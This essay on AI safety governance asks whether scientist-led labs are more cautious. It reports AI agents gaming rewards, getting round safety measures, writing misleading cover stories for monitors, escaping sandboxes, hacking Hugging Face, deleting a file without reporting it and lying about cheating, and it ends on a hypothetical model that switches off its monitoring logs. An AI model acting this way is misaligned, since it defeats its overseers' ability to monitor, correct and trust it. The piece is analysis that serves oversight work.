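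Sector also doesn't reliably show who runs the whole organization. Genentech would count as private industry under Robert Swanson, the venture capitalist who co-founded it, and under Arthur Levinson, a biochemist who became chief executive in 1995. Texas A&M would count as academic even when a former head of the CIA was its president. Los Alamos had a scientist as director before and after industrial firms joined its management. The companies in the Canadian figures handle germs and may have little in common with the social media businesses Amodei had in mind.

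A fairer test would compare companies with one another. Canada's public health agency could also ask each licence holder how many people handle pathogens and what professional background the person in charge has. But companies have only about six incidents a year. If scientists ran half of the licensed companies, a decade might yield 30 incidents in each group, enough to detect a twofold difference in rates but not a 25% difference.

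Until somebody collects such data, the fifth premise has very little support as it applies to everyday containment. Companies did better than universities in both the Canadian rates and the survey, while the audits are weak evidence of the opposite. Sector is a poor stand-in for leadership, so none of this should move anyone far from even odds. A reasonable guess is about a 40% chance that organizations led by non-scientists are worse at everyday containment. There are no comparable rates for how often organizations give up risky projects or accept an outside check, which matter more to Amodei's argument.

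### Doctors who run hospitals

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher in London, studies whether organizations do better when led by experts in their main work. For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), she looked up the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease). Hospitals with a doctor in charge had quality scores about 25% higher than those without one. She had earlier found that research universities led by more highly cited scholars went on to do better in research.

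Her explanation is that experts understand the work, set higher standards and have more credibility with the people they lead. This is plausible and could apply to safety. A virologist will probably notice sooner than an accountant that a containment procedure makes no sense, and colleagues may be more willing to accept a virologist's correction.

Goodall acknowledged that a comparison at a single point in time can't show that doctors make hospitals better, because the best hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors as chief executives. Even if doctors do make hospitals better, performance isn't the same as caution. The two overlap a good deal in hospitals, where patients die every week, rankings take death rates into account, and a chief executive who neglects safety will see the results. But in dangerous research, the worst accidents are so rare that a careless laboratory can do well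 for decades.

The bird flu papers of 2012 were very successful by the usual measures of research performance. A university president with the kind of expertise Goodall studies would probably have been good at recruiting Fouchier or Kawaoka. Goodall's research doesn't address whether that president would also have asked them to stop.

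## How AI labs led by scientists and by others have behaved

The companies Amodei was comparing at Davos all do roughly the same work, so their conduct is better evidence for his claim than evidence from hospitals or germ laboratories. But there are only five well-known Western labs to compare, and their leaders can't be clearly divided into scientists and others.

| Lab | Head | Background | Why the label is uncertain |
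|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics, then AI research | It sold shares to the public in November 2026 and answers to investors |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Doctorate in neuroscience, then AI research | He founded a video game company first, and Google owns the lab |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left a computer science degree, then founded and funded start-ups | Its chief scientist has a large say in research |
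| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Left university to run Facebook | Yann LeCun, one of the field's most honoured researchers, was its chief AI scientist for years |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics, then several companies | He warned about AI's dangers long before most executives did |

OpenAI is the hardest to classify. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has a doctorate in computer science. If "scientist-led" means that researchers make the decisions about risky work, OpenAI might qualify, depending on whose view prevails when he and Sam Altman, the chief executive, disagree. Outsiders seldom learn whose does. Google DeepMind is also hard to classify, because the scientist who runs it answers to Google.

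LeCun's and Musk's records on AI risk also complicate Amodei's argument. LeCun is a trained scientist, but he has spent years arguing that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. Musk was worried enough to sign a public letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause on the largest models, yet he launched his own AI company that year.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. The company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the next level of safeguards in place before going further. In the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Few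 companies in any industry have made this kind of commitment in advance.

The promise was never absolute. A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025 the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. To its credit, Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, before establishing that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

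Version 3.0, announced in February, went much further and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve transparency. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that structure.

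By the definition of caution used here, Anthropic gave up a promise to stop and offered more reporting and outside checking instead. Many people who follow the company closely thought this was a bad trade. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them regard it as a broken commitment, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Some critics also say Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them the policy was binding.

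Anthropic defends itself by arguing that stopping alone achieves little. Tom's Hardware reports that in June 2026 the company said it would slow down or pause only if the labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. This argument has some merit. Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead and pauses for six. Its nearest rival reaches the same point after four months and carries on, so the world gains four months rather than six, and a possibly less careful company is now in front.

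But that argument applies only to dangers that any lab's model would bring, such as helping the public make weapons. If a company can't contain its own agents (models that act on their own over many steps), pausing prevents accidents inside that company whatever its rivals do. The old policy covered both kinds of danger, and the case for dropping the pause is much weaker for internal accidents.

The other labs' policies have changed in similar ways. OpenAI adopted its own framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it added a clause, similar to Anthropic's footnote of six months earlier, that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Meta, which was not led by a scientist, said in February 2025 that it would stop developing any model that reached its highest category of risk. Leadership therefore made little difference to whether a lab's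 written policies promised to stop.

### Who has actually stopped?

Anthropic finished a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude to the public only in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known. The delay probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, though nobody can know how much, and it's the best example of restraint by a scientist-led AI company.

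OpenAI also held back the full version of its GPT-2 text generator for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Amodei was then a senior researcher there. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for better security.

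OpenAI's pause is closer to what Anthropic promised in its old policy than anything Anthropic is known to have done since dropping that policy. But OpenAI paused after an accident, as the flu researchers began their moratorium after a public outcry, whereas Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 before anything had gone wrong. This evidence does not show that either company is clearly more cautious.

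### Agreeing on a limit

Both companies now say they want common limits. In September 2026, Amodei argued in an essay that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. On November 23, Pachocki proposed a way to measure where to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it is on average as unsure as someone choosing evenly among ten options, its perplexity is 10. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, which they call the loss:

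perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.3 therefore means a perplexity of about 10, and a loss of 1.6 means about 5. More capable models generally score lower. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on November 30. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control of the future. They want limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

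Jared Kaplan, a former physics professor who co-founded Anthropic and is its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Labs rarely share their loss figures, but he published Anthropic's and said he was eager to work on common measures. He thought a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks, however. It would miss much of what makes models capable, because labs measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve science problems. It would also be easy to game and would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

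That last objection seems right, and it matters because reinforcement learning can also teach models to cheat. A company that stopped at the agreed loss could put its computing power into the second stage and end up with a more capable model that was harder to trust. A limit could still work, since labs could combine loss with other measurements, as Pachocki suggested.

Amodei has since published a second essay. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's principles for legislation include testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs with an employee's access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. The essay is more specific than OpenAI's proposal is about who would do the checking. Still, a scientist at OpenAI suggested the limit, two entrepreneurs endorsed it and a scientist at Anthropic raised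 the technical objections, so the exchange is poor evidence that one kind of leader wants restraint more than the other.

### What the staff think

Six days before Altman and Brockman's post, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

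Insiders worry most about two problems. Models are getting better at gaming the rewards they receive in training, sometimes by getting around safety measures. They also show less of their reasoning, and the most advanced have sometimes written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first.

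OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when that is costly. The point about internal models is sound because an agent can do harm from inside a lab, as OpenAI had already discovered.

The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows what share of the staff agrees with them. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But if the report is roughly accurate, it supports the premise that scientists see dangers early. It also weakens the contrast between the two companies, because researchers at both apparently have the same fears about their chief executives, although Anthropic's has a doctorate and OpenAI's has no degree.

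### Cheating agents

The closest thing to a ranking for containment is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, which had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

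The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The rates for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Lab | Is the head a scientist? | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | No | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes | 4.1% |
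| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | No | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Yes | 62.8% |

The cheating rates show no relationship to leadership. The three models from scientist-led labs average 25% and the other two average 26%. The averages are this close partly by luck, since a different choice of models would change both, but the best and worst results would still count against Amodei's claim. Two Google DeepMind models cheated in 8.0% and 62.8% of runs, and a third, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6%. Hassabis was in charge throughout, so the differences must come from something else, such as how each team trained its model or how much it spent on fixing this fault.

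A model's cheating rate is also a poor measure of how well its maker contains it, so a lab whose models rarely cheat may still have more escapes than one whose models cheat often. OpenAI has the lowest rate in the table, but in July 2026 a group of its agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The escape that led to the September pause came two months later.

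Other tests have found faults on both sides. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most didn't admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorized actions online.

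Gray Swan's results are still some evidence of effort by the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates of cheating, and a company has to work to get an agent to cheat that rarely. The two labs have different kinds of leader, but both sell a great deal to businesses, which don't want an agent that deletes their files.

### Letting METR in

Anthropic's record is best on outside checks, though a check by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, found a problem with the company's own reporting. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and it called this access unprecedented. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes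 that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR's main estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

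Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, similar to Leo Szilard's for withholding his reactor paper in 1940, but in both cases secrecy also protects a lead. An outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable, and a company with only commercial reasons would give the same explanation.

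In its policy, Anthropic promises to treat a dramatic acceleration of progress as a warning sign that calls for more safeguards. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR also read the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR's central estimate of the speedup was a factor of just under two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

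METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems fair, because most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would assume a margin much larger than 1.5%. The public wording was literally true, though, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought the threshold looked crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said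 in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, though it removed nothing. By November, METR could at least tell the public when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company.

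Anthropic's reporting on its own work was too flattering, but the company gave access to the outsiders who discovered this. It did better than the Texas A&M biologists, whose failures came out only because an activist requested the records. Still, Anthropic's flattering reporting is a reason not to rely on scientists' good faith when they describe their own work.

### How the labs rank

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks companies on their overall safety practices. For its December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Eight independent experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

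Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, with Anthropic slightly ahead. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

The index is the most favourable evidence for Amodei's claim, since scientist-led labs came first and third among the five. But OpenAI, which is not led by a scientist, scored higher than Google DeepMind, which is. Meta, also not led by a scientist, trailed OpenAI by far more than OpenAI trailed Anthropic. Companies also earn points for publishing policies and answering questions, so the index partly measures openness. The panel graded Anthropic before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

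### Did the careful people speed up the race?

Critics say that researchers who worried about AI helped start the race that now makes caution so difficult, a charge that a ranking of current practices would miss. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop advanced AI alone. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started another company in 2023. The founders in each case thought the existing labs weren't careful enough, and their new companies added to the competition.

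In 2020, while still at OpenAI, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues showed that a model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. This gave companies a good reason to spend billions on bigger models. Amodei also helped lead the work on GPT-3, which showed how much such models could do. In Anthropic's early years, some people who talked with the company came away believing that it would not launch a model that advanced the frontier, although it never published such a promise. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace.

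The labs reply that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that it's better for careful people to lead its development, because they can then study the strongest models and set standards that others copy. The standards did spread, which a university researcher could hardly have achieved by writing papers. Within eight months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

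Whether taking part was worth it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a careless leading lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10% chance, and that a new, careful lab has a one in four chance of taking the lead from a careless one. By entering, it lowers the overall risk by

0.25 × (20 − 10) = 2.5 percentage points.

A careful lab that is twice as safe as its rival still makes things worse by entering if the added competition makes every lab hurry and this raises the risk by three points. Entering was the right decision if hurrying raises the risk by only one point.

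The critics' case seems strongest for the years before 2022, when few companies were trying to build such models and the new results persuaded others to join. Google, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies would now keep going without Anthropic, so its departure would slow the race only a little. The case for standards has also weakened since then. Other labs adopted the exceptions along with the frameworks, and Anthropic cited competition, which its founders had helped to create, when it explained why it was dropping its pause.

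### What five companies can show

With only five companies to compare, even a perfect result would prove little. If leadership made no difference, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would still have a one in ten chance of taking the top two places, because there are ten possible pairs. In the 2025 index they placed first and third, and the chance of doing at least that well by luck is one in five.

The labs also differ in age, wealth, customers and ownership, any of which could affect how careful they are. SpaceXAI is much younger than Google DeepMind. Meta has long given away many of its models because doing so suited its advertising business, and it cannot recall them once they are released.

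Following one company over time avoids part of the problem, because its leader's training stays the same. Changed circumstances led both Anthropic and OpenAI to shift course substantially. Anthropic, led by Amodei, a scientist, promised in 2023 to pause but withdrew the promise in 2026, after the competition and the company's hopes for regulation had changed. OpenAI, led by Altman, who has no science degree, raced to release products for years, then paused in September 2026 after an agent escaped.

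A modest effect is still possible. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 and its openness to METR fit Amodei's claim, and the two lowest-graded labs in the index are run by entrepreneurs. There is perhaps a 55% chance that AI labs led by scientists are more cautious on average than the others. The chance that their leaders' training is the main reason is lower, perhaps 20%.

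## Who should hold safety authority at AI labs?

If a leader's training explains so little about how careful an AI lab is, it matters more who can stop a launch, and whether that person can do so without harming their own position. Oversight of laboratory and nuclear work has fallen short in different ways. UCLA's safety officers saw people without lab coats in Patrick Harran's laboratory but didn't stop the experiments. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost access to safety calls that its staff had long joined. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated an industry it wanted to succeed, until Congress split it up. Oppenheimer gave independent advice about the hydrogen bomb and later lost his security clearance.

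Whoever holds safety authority needs access to the facts, the power to stop the work, independence from those who gain if it continues, and protection from dismissal. Hardly anyone has all four. For example, a chief executive can stop almost anything but usually gains a lot from going ahead. An outside critic is independent but often doesn't know what is happening in the lab.

### What NASA separated after Columbia

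NASA tried to give its engineers all four after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. In January 2003, foam insulation hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers turned them down. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling that decision wrong but never sent it. On February 1, the wing failed as *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

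The accident's investigators found that the managers responsible for the shuttle's cost and schedule could also waive its technical requirements. They recommended giving that power to an independent technical authority, so that a manager who was running late could no longer excuse a broken requirement. The authority would own the requirements, grant any waivers and check that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

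NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to hold it for particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, reorganized it around the engineering departments of the agency's field centres. He kept the engineers' chain of command separate from the project managers'. Engineers who disagree with a manager can appeal up to the administrator.

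In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, voted against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might come off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objection but didn't fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely. O'Connor kept his job for another five years, and Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator.

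O'Connor and Scolese had access, independence and protection, but the final power to stop the launch stayed with Griffin, the administrator, who was also responsible for the schedule. Even so, he had to overrule them openly, whereas in 2003 the engineers' doubts never got past middle managers. The separation was still in place in August 2024, when NASA's engineering and safety officials had a formal say in the decision to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its two astronauts.

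### Chief executives and safety officers

The leading AI labs mix the two jobs more than NASA does. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and what to develop or release. The officer, a member of staff, also reviews major contracts and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. The policy's governance rules don't cover disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, give the officer a fixed term, or require the board's consent to a dismissal.

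Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He has very good access to information about the models, and he knows them well enough to be hard to mislead. But he has little independence, because he co-founded the company and gains if its models sell. Giving a scientist in his position authority over safety has the same weakness as leaving a principal investigator to report his own violations.

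Anthropic partly makes up for this by showing its full risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of those complaints. If a complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. These are good rules, since a problem that 200 people know about is hard to hide. But people who know about a problem may still go along with it. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Rogelberg.

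OpenAI gives its safety staff less formal power. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman, or somebody he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, for a year at a time.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior employees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review the plan for handling a model that approaches a dangerous level of ability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Executives would find it harder to pressure a whole council than one officer. But outsiders can't tell whether any single member could stop a launch, or what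 would happen if Google's management disagreed with the council.

### Boards, trusts and the stock market

A board can overrule a chief executive, and most of its members don't have to work for the company. Anthropic has added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

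Executives normally tell the board and the Trust about their decision on a risk report only after making it. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Williams and Freund describe this requirement as additional oversight for special cases. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave the decision on a dangerous release to the board.

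The Trust keeps its four seats on Anthropic's board, but the company's listing in November 2026 changed who elects the other three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written in October, explains that before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors with preferred shares elected the third director. The seven co-founders now have 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of all three.

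According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

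The listing therefore protects the company's leaders from impatient investors, which helps if they want to delay a launch, but it doesn't protect anyone from the leaders themselves. The founders have a great deal of money at stake, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting them overrule the Trust if the employees join them. He thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

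The Trust's membership supports his view. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees: Stubbs, the head of a global health organization, the head of a foreign policy think tank, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. They are well qualified to judge whether executives are being honest with them, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a model is safe. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. He may have been fully independent until he left, but a waiting period before trustees can take jobs at the company would remove the doubt.

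Vacancies can also weaken the Trust's control of the board. In early October one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, so the other directors could have tied a vote with the Trust's directors, though not outnumbered them. As loops points out, the chief executive normally gets the casting vote in a tie. While the seat was empty, Amodei could therefore have won a vote against the directors chosen by the Trust, which was created to check him.

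OpenAI's equivalent has more direct power over a launch. The company's non-profit foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to these terms with California's attorney general in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

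OpenAI's history also shows that legal power can have little effect in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so this wasn't a clean test of safety authority, but any director considering halting a valuable launch will remember it.

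### Evaluators and the law

Outside evaluators such as METR depend least on the lab for money and career advancement, but they also have the least power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the labs, and neither it nor METR can block a launch. Although a lab can't fire an outside evaluator, it can choose not to invite one back.

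Anthropic requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public risk report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, so such reviews should become more common. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see nearly everything, apart from what the law prevents the company from sharing. They can publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential details, but Anthropic decides what to do about the criticism.

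Laws add some duties that a lab can't drop when competition gets fierce:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What large developers publish or submit | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Much the same | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
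| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power over a launch | None in advance | None in advance | The European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

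Companies sign the EU's code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable, so the company still makes the first decision. A fine of $1 million would be negligible for a company worth over a trillion dollars, so California's law probably works mainly through publicity.

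The US government has intervened in AI model launches without a licensing law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in the summer of 2026, fears about cyberattacks led officials to restrict or delay access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The article calls this "improvised regulation" and compares what three chief executives want instead. Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Hassabis prefers a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Altman proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

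Amodei asked for the strongest outside check of the three, which is awkward for the Davos argument even if the two positions are compatible. His critics say he asked for it because big labs can afford a complicated approval process and small rivals can't.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

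The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced models open to monitoring. The three said in a public letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

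Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has good reasons to control what information is shared outside it, and someone who does valuable safety work can still break a confidentiality rule. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed an engineer who shared equally sensitive details with, say, a supplier, but outsiders can't tell because the company hasn't described the information or the breach in detail.

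The fired OpenAI researchers had little protection, whoever is right about their dismissal. After losing their jobs, they addressed their letter to three bodies at OpenAI (the Mission Advisory Council, the Safety Advisory Group, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee), according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Those bodies could have helped them more before they were fired. It isn't clear that California's law would have helped either. It protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with it, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

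The researchers also say that the affair has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the harm extends beyond three careers to outside evaluations, because evaluators learn much of what they know by talking to employees. A lab can let evaluators in and still tell them very little if its staff are nervous. A simple improvement would be to require a lab to get the consent of an independent board committee before dismissing anyone who works with outside evaluators. The lab could still dismiss people who leak secrets, but it would first have to show the committee the evidence.

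### A fault found a week before launch

Suppose a lab plans to launch a new model in a week. Its safety team has just discovered that when the model works as an agent for several hours, it sometimes switches off the logs staff use to monitor it. The team wants six weeks to fix this, but a rival will probably launch a similar model within a month.

The chief executive hears about it the same day and can cancel the launch with one message. Say the delay would cost the company $400 million, and that the fault has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is

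0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion,

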